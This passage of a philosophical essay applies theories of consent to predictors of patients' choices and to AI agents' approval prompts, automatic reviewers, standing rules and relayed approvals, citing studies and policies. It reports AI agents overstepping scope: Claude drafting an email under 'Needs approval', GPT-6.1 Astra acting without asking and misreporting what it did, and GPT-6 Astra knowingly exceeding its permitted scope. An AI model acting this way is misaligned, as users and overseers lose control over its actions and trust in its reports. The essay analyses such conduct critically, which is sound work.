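### Reading desires and reading decisions

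Renzo's two imaginary devices illustrate the difference. If the desire reader showed Ben that Ann would like him to have her car, he could sensibly put off asking anyone else for theirs, but he couldn't take Ann's until the waiver reader lit up.

Renzo stipulates that everyone is connected to the devices involuntarily, because choosing to connect might itself be a way of telling people things. The light is a sign of Ann's decision in the way that sweat is a sign of being hot. She doesn't intend Ben to learn anything from it, so she isn't communicating with him. A communicationist can accept this and conclude that Ben still has no permission, whereas for an attitudinalist the waiver reader is as good as a "yes".

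Software that predicts choices estimates what someone will want or choose from what she has said and done before. Unlike the waiver reader, it registers nothing at the moment she decides.

### The porch in the hurricane

Gerver (2020), in *Inferring Consent Without Communication*, argues that such estimates can sometimes be enough. In her case Hurricane, which Renzo quotes, a storm threatens to destroy a man's porch while he is abroad. His neighbour Katya can save it by propping it up, but she would have to enter his property. He has heard about the storm and can't reach her. Katya knows that people generally care a great deal about their porches, so she infers that he has waived his right to keep her out, or at least decided that he would like to. She can also infer that he expects her to infer this, since he knows that she knows how people feel about porches.

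Gerver agrees with Dougherty that each party must know that the other knows of the consent, but holds that the parties can sometimes know this from facts about the world, without anyone communicating.

Wanting to waive a right isn't the same as waiving it. Katya has good reason to think that the man wants the porch to survive, but less reason to think that he has decided anything about who may come in, since someone following the forecast from a hotel room may do nothing but worry.

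Renzo's objection would apply even if the owner had made up his mind. Suppose he decides on a whim that nobody may enter, even in a storm. Katya would have the same evidence and draw the same conclusion, because she is relying on what people usually want. Her inference is not sensitive to his decision. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" has the same fault. It is nearly always right in a car whose owner fills the tank every evening, but it would still read "full" if the tank were empty.

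The waiver reader does not light up if the owner keeps his claim, even if keeping it is out of character. This is why, for Renzo, full consent depends on signs of the actual decision. By this test, the entry in Rosa's notes app was a sign, but a long habit of deleting old files would not have been.

### Accuracy and respect

Renzo grants, for the sake of argument, that general knowledge may still be the better guide across many cases, but he prefers signs anyway. He argues that autonomy is primarily a value to respect rather than promote, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Promoting autonomy means trying to make people's decisions prevail as often as possible. Respecting it means abiding by the decision this person has made, even if a policy of disregarding some decisions would give effect to more of them in the long run.

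Renzo sees a similar concern in criminal law, where it seems wrong to punish someone on statistical evidence alone. If a court convicted a man because nearly everyone in the crowd with him had broken the law, it would have convicted him even if he had been innocent.

An attitudinalist who cares only whether the waiver is present can explain part of this without Pettit's distinction. Suppose a hundred owners are abroad during the hurricane, and ninety have decided to let a neighbour in while ten have decided not to. A neighbour who relies on general knowledge always enters, while one who uses a waiver reader that is wrong one time in five enters only when it indicates a waiver.

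| Method | Correct judgements | Unwilling owners whose property the neighbour enters | Willing owners whose porches get no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Faulty waiver reader | 80 | 2 | 18 |

Using the less accurate method violates the rights of eight fewer people. Predictions based on general knowledge are wrong about exactly those owners whose decisions are unusual, and these owners most need the power to refuse. So an attitudinalist already has a reason not to judge a method by its overall accuracy.

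This reason no longer applies if a predictor is more accurate for both groups. Suppose it is right about 99 per cent of willing owners and 99 per cent of unwilling ones. It might still be insensitive in Renzo's sense. For example, it could sort owners by temperament, so its output for an easy-going owner would still have been "yes" if he had refused on a whim. An attitudinalist should nevertheless prefer it to the faulty reader. For an attitudinalist, the neighbour's method affects only how culpable she is, and it is hard to see why using better evidence would make her more culpable.

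Renzo claims only that the consent is defective when the owner really has waived his right, not that the neighbour lacks permission. He objects that the owner's decision made no difference to what she did. Many people would agree. Someone whose housemate always guessed her answers correctly, and so never asked, might well object. This is a good argument that people want more from consent than correct guesses, but it doesn't show that a neighbour who guesses correctly violates a right.

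### Inferred, presumed and hypothetical consent

In Hurricane, Katya infers consent by drawing a conclusion, which may be false, about what the owner has decided. Presuming consent means treating a person as having consented unless there is enough evidence that she has not. Hypothetical consent is what a person would give under certain conditions, such as being awake or knowing the facts.

Opt-out rules for organ donation allow doctors to take a dead person's organs if she never registered an objection. People often call this presumed consent. Govert den Hartogh argues in *Can consent be presumed?* (2011) that whether the name makes sense depends on what consent is. If consent is a mental state, others may presume it when they have reason to suppose that the dead person was in favour of donation. Den Hartogh thinks consent is a public act of authorisation. If so, someone who favoured donation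 but never authorised it did not consent, and others can't make up for the missing act by presuming it. He concludes that existing opt-out systems do not meet the requirement that the dead person consented.

The presumption is doubtful on most attitudinal accounts too. A person can favour donation without having decided to permit it, just as Ella wanted a kiss she had not yet decided to allow. Others who never register an objection may never have thought about donation, like Farid with his lawn.

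Silence can sometimes signal consent, however. Den Hartogh (2011), in *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs*, holds that under certain conditions a failure to object can count as genuine consent by convention or law. Bolinger's account suggests two such conditions: people generally know what silence means, and they can easily object. An agent can't assume that either condition holds when its user hasn't answered a message.

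| Kind of consent | What is true of the person | Permission if consent is an attitude | Permission if consent is an outward act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit | She stays silent where silence signals consent | Yes, if she has decided to allow the act | Yes |
| Inferred | Evidence suggests that she has decided to allow the act | Yes, if she has | No |
| Presumed | Nobody has enough evidence that she did not consent | Yes, if she did decide to allow the act | No |
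| Hypothetical | She would consent under certain conditions | No | No |

### Why hypothetical consent can still matter

Hypothetical consent is not a kind of consent on either view, but it often seems relevant to what others may do. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) begins with an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors usually need consent for a transfusion, and it seems to matter that she would give it if she were awake.

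One objection is that a normative power has no effect until someone exercises it. A thirsty person gets no relief from the fact that there would have been water if it had rained. Another objection, which Enoch calls the Transitivity Argument, can be put as follows:

1. Suppose that the transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
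3. If one thing holds because of another, which holds because of a third, then it holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. The patient might have consented out of fear of death, trust in doctors or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible whichever of these motives she had, the fact that she would consent explains why it is permissible better than any one motive does. Enoch compares this with solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but a biologist may explain more by citing its solubility than by citing its structure.

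This shows how hypothetical consent could matter, but not when it does. To address that, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions for religious reasons. The other is afraid of needles and regards the fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because only the Christian Scientist's refusal would express a commitment central to who she is.

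Enoch separates two concerns that people call autonomy. Nonalienation is a person's interest in living by her own deep commitments. Sovereignty is her interest in having the last word on matters that are hers to decide. If Enoch insists on having the salt and his daughter keeps it from him for the sake of his health, she infringes his sovereignty, even though none of his deep commitments depends on salt. Hypothetical consent can address the concern about alienation but not the one about sovereignty, which depends on what a person actually decides. Enoch thinks this explains why, after someone has refused sex, what she would have said in other circumstances can't make it permissible.

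Doctors can act on what an unconscious patient would choose without overriding her sovereignty, because she can't exercise it, whereas a user who is merely busy still can. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend his book if asked, but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking. Even if a program could predict perfectly that he would say yes, that would be no reason to borrow the book without asking.

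### Software that predicts patients' choices

Doctors and relatives often have to decide for patients who can't. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate, such as a close relative, should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Software can help only with the factual question.

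Surrogates need help because most people leave no advance instructions, and those that exist often don't fit the situation, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical predictor that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Large surveys would record people's age, occupation, religion and other characteristics, along with the treatments they would want in different situations. A model would then estimate what a given patient would probably want.

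Critics objected that the patient's own values should guide her treatment, not correlations across a population. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed a personalised predictor, a large language model further trained on material by or about the individual patient. It comes closer to what Enoch means by nonalienation, since it would draw on her own values rather than those of people like her.

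Nobody has yet built and tested the full proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite two related results:

- A prototype that used somewhat different machine-learning methods reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. Its developers describe this as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. They include Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticised the proposal.
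- Outside medicine, a language model personalised with interview data predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85 per cent accuracy. This approaches the consistency of people's own answers when researchers ask them again two weeks later.

The medical figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often patients choose each option. If seven in ten would accept a treatment, a program that always returned "accept" would be right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about the patient. The comparison with surrogates is also uncertain. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates do no better than chance, whereas the developers consider about 70 per cent typical or better.

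Researchers also can't check a prediction against the wishes of someone who can no longer express them. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues recommend asking competent people about imagined situations and comparing their answers with the predictions, which at least allows a fair test of software against relatives. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways, so a prediction that matches last year's answer may be wrong now.

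Some critics doubt that accuracy would be enough. Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient's former autonomy requires understanding her personal reasons, which comes from knowing her and her story. Earp and colleagues reply that people don't always form preferences by reasoning, and that whether a model can understand reasons depends on what "understand" means. Sharadin points out that the wording or politeness of a prompt can substantially change a model's output. Earp and colleagues think better prompting can reduce this problem, and note that framing also affects human judgement. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised predictor and proposes a different AI tool.

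Even a perfect predictor of choices would return "refuse" for both Enoch's Christian Scientist and his patient who is afraid of needles. To treat them differently, doctors would need to know whether each patient identifies with the refusal. Enoch also imagines a weak-willed Christian Scientist who, if he were awake, would accept the transfusion against his deepest commitment. Enoch is unsure whether doctors should follow the choice this patient would make or his commitment, so it is unclear what developers should train such a predictor to forecast.

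If an unconscious patient did not decide about an operation beforehand, she has made no waiver for a predictor to detect. The predictor can at most estimate hypothetical consent, which is what she would have agreed to if asked. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style to use the software earlier, while the person can still decide. It would draft her advance instructions, and she would edit and approve them. Doctors could then rely on the approved instructions.

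### Acting before anyone can ask

Renzo doesn't think Katya should leave the porch to the storm. He holds that when the conditions for consent are absent, acting on a reasonable expectation of what someone would authorise may be permissible, but it is not consensual. In Enoch's example, a man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and a bystander who shares no language with him physically holds him back. The man objects, but he would agree if he knew the bridge was unstable. In both cases there is no time to get an informed answer, and waiting would probably mean losing something the person cares about more than being left alone.

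A justification of this kind lasts only as long as the obstacle to asking. If Katya's neighbour manages to telephone and tells her to stay out, she can't justify continuing by saying that he would normally have agreed. The justification also doesn't shift risk to him, as consent can. If she damages his fence on the way in, she can't say that he accepted the risk. On Bolinger's view, if he had decided to keep her out, she would owe him compensation, because he did nothing to induce her mistake.

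When little is at stake, acting on a prediction of consent may require less urgency. Dougherty suggested to Enoch the example of gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake her at the last stop. She would probably welcome it, and a mistake would do her little harm.

Suppose the owner of the porch has an agent that manages his house and can pay a builder from his account. If the storm will arrive before he can reply, a well-supported prediction that he would consent may justify paying for a temporary repair. If a message would reach him in time, the same prediction justifies only getting a quote and sending it to him. The agent needs less evidence to hold back than to act, because if it predicts that he would refuse, it doesn't need anyone's consent to leave his money unspent.

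## Approval prompts and standing permissions as consent

When an agent needs its user's permission, it can ask her each time, let another model decide, or follow rules she wrote in advance. Current products use all three methods, and some combine them. Much of the published data concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer.

### Three ways of collecting permission

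With per-action approval, the agent describes its next action and waits for the user to click "allow" or "deny". If she reads the description, clicking "allow" is good evidence that she has decided to permit that action. It is also a clear signal, because people know what both buttons mean and can press either as easily. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every command and file change.

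With automatic review, a second model decides which actions go ahead. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and describes it as making permission decisions "on your behalf". The model's verdict is neither the user's decision nor a signal from her, since she has only typed her instructions and left the mode on. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans have started in this mode since August 2026, so many users never chose it. They see a notice and can switch the mode off with a keystroke, so leaving it on is a signal they could easily avoid giving. At most, it signals that they accept this way of screening actions, not that they permit any particular action.

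Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so it has to find the user's permission in what she typed. The developers removed the agent's commentary so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer that the user had implicitly agreed. Under the reviewer's instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

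This is close to a communicative specification of consent, and its errors are often about scope. In a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the system let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said covered the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

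With standing rules, the user decides in advance about a type of action, usually by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". An "allow" rule can express a real decision about actions she hasn't pictured, just as the pool owner's invitation covered a neighbour he wasn't thinking about. But she may misjudge what the rule allows. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. It reports that 5 per cent allowed every command and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same because such a program can do almost anything on the computer. Someone who allowed any Python program may have thought she was permitting a few harmless scripts. If most users would make that mistake, the rule fails Bolinger's requirement that people generally know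 what a signal permits.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer either constant prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. In one test, they set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user who picks "Needs approval" is telling the operator to ask her first, even when her request may cover a draft that few people would object to. She can't signal that she accepts the model's inferences if she doesn't know that it makes them.

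Five of the 21 proposals predict the user's rules, typically from her request or from what the agent is doing, and never ask her for one. On any account that requires a signal, these systems at best predict consent. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents generally did better on this, but Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw access to a folder in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A user who says "stop" withdraws her consent on most accounts, but the software keeps its access to the folder.

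### An experiment with the three designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether standing rules give a person the most control, since she sets them calmly and before anything has happened. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had assigned. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond those tasks, such as trying to buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet and read the user's bank transactions.

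One group allowed or denied each action. In the second group, a model ran eight of the actions by itself and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Members of the third group first wrote one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Rules written in advance |
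|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on permissions | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreach approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they trailed per-action approval by about 20 percentage points. They trailed automatic review by about 14.5 points, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent writing the rules. Yan assigned some of the third group after random assignment had ended, although the participants recruited before then showed a similar pattern. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

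The rules did so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when the prompt appeared. Yan's data cannot show why they approved so many, partly because this group saw prompts only for actions they had chosen to be asked about, and people who want to be asked may already be more open to saying yes.

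The results do not show that the assistant acted without consent. Yan defines overreach by the task, but a person offered a lounge pass she didn't ask for can decide she wants it. In the rules group, all 31 participants who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call. On a communicative account, all 133 approvals created permissions, and the figure for overreach stopped may be lower partly because people accepted offers.

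Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted an assistant to treat actions like these. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group answered "never" about an action but then set an "ask" rule that covered it. When prompted, these participants approved 24 of the 56. They may have changed their minds, or they may have clicked without thinking. An attitudinalist would need to know which, and the record of clicks cannot show this.

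### How often people approve

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a figure of 97 per cent. The high rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most prompts probably concern routine commands that a careful user would also approve. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they evidently do object to some requests. But people may reject a plan just to have it revised, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

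An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. The company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users do. Anthropic also produced the figures itself and published them to explain why it was making automatic review the default.

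Programmers' descriptions of their habits fit this pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half of those 107 said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and about a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Others clicked through requests because they had a deadline.

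According to the study, repeated approval may reflect tiredness or time pressure, and designers should not treat it as a stable preference. This is a problem for systems that learn from past clicks. Michael and Roesner found two proposals that turn a user's choices into lasting policy without giving her a way to prevent or undo the change. A user who approves forty requests to finish an afternoon's work could then stop receiving approval prompts.

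### What an unread click is worth

Suppose Rosa's agent is still freeing up space on her phone, and she now approves its requests without reading them. She may have decided at the start to let it do whatever it needs to in her downloads folder, and that decision covers routine deletions there even if she doesn't read each prompt. Or she may have decided nothing and just want the prompts to go away.

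| Rosa clicks "allow", and | Attitudinalism | Strict communicationism | Hybrid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| she has read the prompt and agrees | Permission | Permission | Permission |
| she hasn't read it but had already decided to allow such actions | Permission, from the earlier decision | Permission | Permission, if the click expresses that decision |
| she hasn't read it and has decided nothing | No permission | Permission, if the prompt is clear and refusing is easy | No permission |

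For an attitudinalist, the click matters only as evidence, and Anthropic's experiment suggests how weak that evidence can be. In the earlier calculation, a click raised the probability that Rosa permitted the deletion from 0.6 to 0.83, on the assumption that 30 per cent of unwilling users click "approve". The testers approved the dangerous command 86.4 per cent of the time. If Rosa is like them, and if willing users always approve, the probability after a click is:

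0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.864) ≈ 0.63

If unwilling users approve as often as the testers who had already seen 50 prompts, an approval raises the probability that the user is willing only from 0.6 to about 0.61, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. If unwilling users refuse at the testers' overall rate, and willing users refuse by mistake one time in a hundred, a refusal lowers the probability from 0.6 to about 0.10. An attitudinalist should therefore give little weight to a tired user's approvals and a great deal to her refusals. The calculation assumes that none of the testers wanted the dangerous command to run, but some may not have minded, since the files weren't theirs.

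Strict communicationists can accept all these numbers and still hold that Rosa gave permission. They have more difficulty with prompts that people cannot understand. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions", but a programmer may see a long technical command. Many of the programmers surveyed check only part of the request, such as the file it names. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected. If the words on the screen don't convey the consequence to an ordinary user, her click doesn't signal permission for it.

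Communicationists who require an intention may agree with the attitudinalists here. On Manson's account, for example, a person who clicks only to get a prompt out of the way lacks the necessary intention, so her click is more like the colonel's prepared order, sent by accident.

On a hybrid account, many clicks on approval prompts are not consent, because the user did not mentally assent to the action they approved. An operator with a complete log of approvals would then lack permission for some of the logged actions and would not be able to tell which ones.

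### Who bears the risk of a careless click

A natural reply is that Rosa could have read the prompt. Bolinger would say that she took on the risk by giving a signal she could easily have withheld, as the car's owner did when she offered her flatmate the car without thinking. An attitudinalist who accepts Ferzan's rule about culpable misleading can reach the same result if Rosa was reckless. This seems right for a single clear prompt. If an agent asks once a week whether it may delete something, and Rosa says yes without looking, she has little to complain about.

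The designer decides how often the user has to answer approval prompts. Suppose Ben asks Ann's permission sixty times a day, for things like borrowing a pen, opening a window or moving her coat. By the afternoon she is saying "yes, fine" to everything without looking up. He then asks whether he may sell her bicycle, and she says "yes, fine". Ann was careless, but Ben can't fairly hold her to that answer, because his constant questions led her to stop listening and he knew she had stopped when he asked about the bicycle.

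Bolinger's account can explain this verdict in two ways. One is that Ann's signal was harder to avoid than it looks. Saying "no" takes a second, but she would have to attend to all sixty questions to know when to say it, and Bolinger counts the burden of avoiding a signal on every occasion, not just once. Permission prompts create the same burden, since Anthropic writes that they require developers to make dozens or even hundreds of security decisions a day. If Rosa saw 200 prompts a day, checking each for 20 seconds would take more than an hour. A click she could easily have avoided at five prompts a day is much harder to avoid at 200.

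The other explanation is that Ben has good evidence against taking Ann's "yes" at face value. An operator that has measured how rarely people refuse a dangerous command has similar evidence about their clicks, at least late in a long session. It can still rely on clicks for routine actions, where a mistake does little harm and most users are willing anyway. For a command that could destroy someone's work, it would need something better, such as a separate question in plain words that appears rarely enough for people to read it. Anthropic responded to its data by moving most decisions to automatic review. This addresses the danger but not the lack of consent, because an action can be safe without the user having permitted it.

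In the operator's defence, users often have other options. They can confine the agent to an isolated part of the computer, write narrower rules or stop using it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and a programmer who selects that mode has accepted a risk more deliberately than one who clicks through prompts. The better the alternatives, the fairer it is to leave the risk of careless clicks with the user. If she can choose only between endless prompts and a reviewer she can't inspect, as Michael and Roesner found was often true, her choice of prompts is very weak evidence that she accepted that risk, and weaker still if her employer chose the tool.

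Even a user who bears the risk of her own careless approvals bears it only for herself. If Rosa carelessly approves the removal of pictures from the album she shares with Teo, her carelessness is no reason for him to bear the loss, since he hasn't clicked anything.

### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

Prompts and rules protect a user only if the agent does what they require. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Whether it did depends partly on what the refusals covered. Someone who won't let an agent open her password file may be ruling out only that step or anything that needs her password. A refusal has a scope, just as consent does, but a "deny" button usually doesn't let the user specify it.

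When the reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and let the user decide. This limit is useful because the agent might not follow the instruction.

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model with a problem of this kind. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model performed worse than its predecessor at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It would proceed with a task without asking the user for permission, and at times it used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest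 with users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

A model that acts without asking may have failed to recognise that it needed permission, or it may have recognised this and continued. The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed evidence of the second failure. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulated cyberattack tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have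 affected its behaviour.

In those cases, a control that the model can't override would help, such as withholding the access it would need. A better test for consent would not have helped, because the model had already correctly identified its limits. False reports like GPT-6.1 Astra's make the problem worse, because a user who doesn't know what an agent is doing can't tell when to withdraw her permission.

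## Consent passed on or given by an agent

An agent that does a whole task itself can ask the user questions directly. Many agents instead hand part of the work to other agents, which have only the first agent's report of what the user approved. Agents may also accept terms of service on their users' behalf, sometimes without asking them. In both cases, software stands between the person giving consent and the party receiving it.

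### "The user has approved this"

Suppose Rosa also keeps copies of her albums with a photo company, which runs its own agent. Her assistant sends that agent a message: "Rosa has approved deleting every album from before 2021." The company has a duty to Rosa not to delete her albums, and Rosa is the one who can release it from that duty. The message is only a report that she has done so, and it may be false even if nobody meant to deceive. She may have approved a shorter list, or the assistant may have inferred her approval from her request for more space.

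The company is then in the position of the doctor with the unsigned form. If Rosa has neither decided to allow the deletion nor said anything that permits it, the company has no permission on any of the accounts, however reliable the assistant usually is. But Rosa chose her assistant, unlike the patient, who had not chosen the nurse. If she has told the photo company to treat the assistant's messages as hers, she has invited the company to rely on them, and it is fairer for her to bear the loss. If she has told it nothing, Bolinger would call the company's mistake merely rational and hold that the company owes her compensation.

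An accurate report can also fail to show that the company has permission. Rosa may have told the assistant that it could delete the albums from her phone, but that does not permit the company to delete its own copies. If she asked the assistant to pass her answer on, it is a messenger, like Ken in Pool Party, and her request already expresses her decision.

| Account | What the photo company's agent should check |
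|---|---|
| Attitudinalism | Whether Rosa has decided to allow the deletion, which it can judge from how the assistant learned this and how often the assistant is wrong |
| Strict communicationism | Rosa's own words or click: whether they came from her, cover this deletion by this company, and still stand |
| Hybrid account | Her words or click, and whether she meant them |
| Bolinger's account | Whether Rosa did something that invited the company to rely on the message, and whether anything suggests a mistake |
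| Renzo's full consent | Whether the assistant would have sent a different message if Rosa had refused |

Errors also build up along a chain of agents. Suppose each agent has an independent 97 per cent chance of passing on the limits of an approval correctly. The chance that the limits are still right after four handovers is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. The obvious remedy is to send Rosa's exact words with every message, so that the last agent can interpret them itself. Communicationists need those words because, on their view, the words are the consent. Attitudinalists should want them too, since they are better evidence of her decision than a fourth-hand summary. Before permanently deleting anything, the last agent would do even better to ask her.

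### Rules for relayed instructions

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It recognises three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and users. Other agents can take part in a conversation without being principals, and Claude does not have to follow their instructions. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands.

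When one Claude model hands work to others, it acts as their operator or user, so they can treat what it tells them as coming from a principal. It treats what they send back only as information. The statement "Rosa has approved this" therefore carries more weight when the coordinating model sends it than when it receives it. This is a sensible rule about whom a model should obey, but it does not settle whether Rosa consented. If the coordinating model is wrong that Rosa approved deleting her albums, the other models will delete them without her permission even though they followed their principal correctly.

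Anthropic also says that if unverified text in the user's part of the conversation is presented as coming from the operator, Claude should normally give it no more trust than it would give the user. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request to be more cautious. By the same reasoning, an agent handling relayed messages could accept "Rosa says stop" on weak evidence but ask for stronger evidence before acting on "Rosa says go ahead".

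In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec similarly gave quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default, although someone with authority could expressly delegate it to them. Under that rule, Rosa could tell an agent to follow the instructions in a particular document, but a claim of authority in the document itself would not be enough.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose records of authority that software can check. Each agent has its own identity and does not pose as its user. Each delegation states its limits. For example, an employee might let an email agent read her mailbox only while the agent is operating inside the company's network. If an agent passes on part of its job, the next agent's authority must be narrower than the first agent's, which is called attenuation. The system checks the agent's identity and inherited authority before every action.

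Ibrahim and Li contrast this with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. OAuth records the user's consent in a token, a digital credential whose contents stay fixed once issued. This works for an application with a fixed routine, but less well for agents, which may choose actions that nobody listed in advance and delegate them to other agents.

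Attenuation means that an agent can pass on no more authority than it has, and ordinary consent has the same limit. Ann cannot lend out her sister's car without authority, and an assistant that may only sort Rosa's albums cannot let another agent delete them. But an unbroken chain of authority shows at most that Rosa let her assistant decide, not that she approved a particular deletion. Whether she can consent through a delegate is a further question.

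### Whose "I agree" it is

Suppose Rosa's assistant finds an online storage service for her files and clicks "I agree". The terms let the service scan her pictures to improve its image search. Rosa has never heard of the service.

Rosa has no attitude to the scanning, just as Farid had none to people crossing his lawn. If the assistant compared several sets of terms and chose these, that may count as a decision, but the objection to be waived is Rosa's. An attitudinalist therefore has to look for an earlier attitude of hers. If Rosa said "Accept whatever terms you need to", she may have decided to allow whatever her assistant agreed to. On this reading, her earlier decision waives the objection, and the click only determines which acts that decision covers.

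The pool owner's invitation likewise covered a neighbour he had not thought of, but he knew that his guests would be swimming. Rosa has left open both which service is used and what it may do. If the terms also let the service sell her pictures, it is hard to believe that she had already decided to allow that. A general delegation gives better evidence of her attitude if it names the kind of act and sets a limit, such as "any storage plan under €5 a month that doesn't use my pictures for anything else". If all she said was "free up space", she may have no relevant attitude.

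Communicationists have to explain whose act the click is. One answer is that Rosa agreed by using the assistant as an instrument, as people give orders by letter. But a letter's author decides what it says, and here the software selected both the service and the terms. Another answer is that Rosa's act was her instruction to the assistant. The service never saw that instruction, so on accounts that require evidence or uptake, something has to convey it to the service.

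Manson's account requires Rosa to intend the service to recognise her intention. She could have this intention towards whichever services the assistant selects, provided she knows that the assistant accepts terms. On Bolinger's account, setting an agent to work could itself signal acceptance if people generally knew that it did and could easily prevent it. Many new users probably don't know this. A hybrid account requires both a general decision by Rosa and a click that expresses it, so a vague instruction may fail either requirement.

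Some consent seems impossible to delegate. A person can let a friend order her lunch or lend out her car, but she cannot authorise a friend to agree to sex for her, however carefully she words the authorisation. Attitudinalists can explain this by saying that she must herself be willing at the time. Communicationists would need to explain why a delegate's signal is enough for lending the car but not for sex. The higher stakes explain only part of the difference, since patients can appoint someone to make grave medical decisions if they become unable to make their own.

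### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency deals with people who act for someone else, called the principal. A person has actual authority to do an act if the principal's words or conduct towards him give him good reason to believe that she wants him to do it. He has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct give an outsider good reason to believe that he may act for her.

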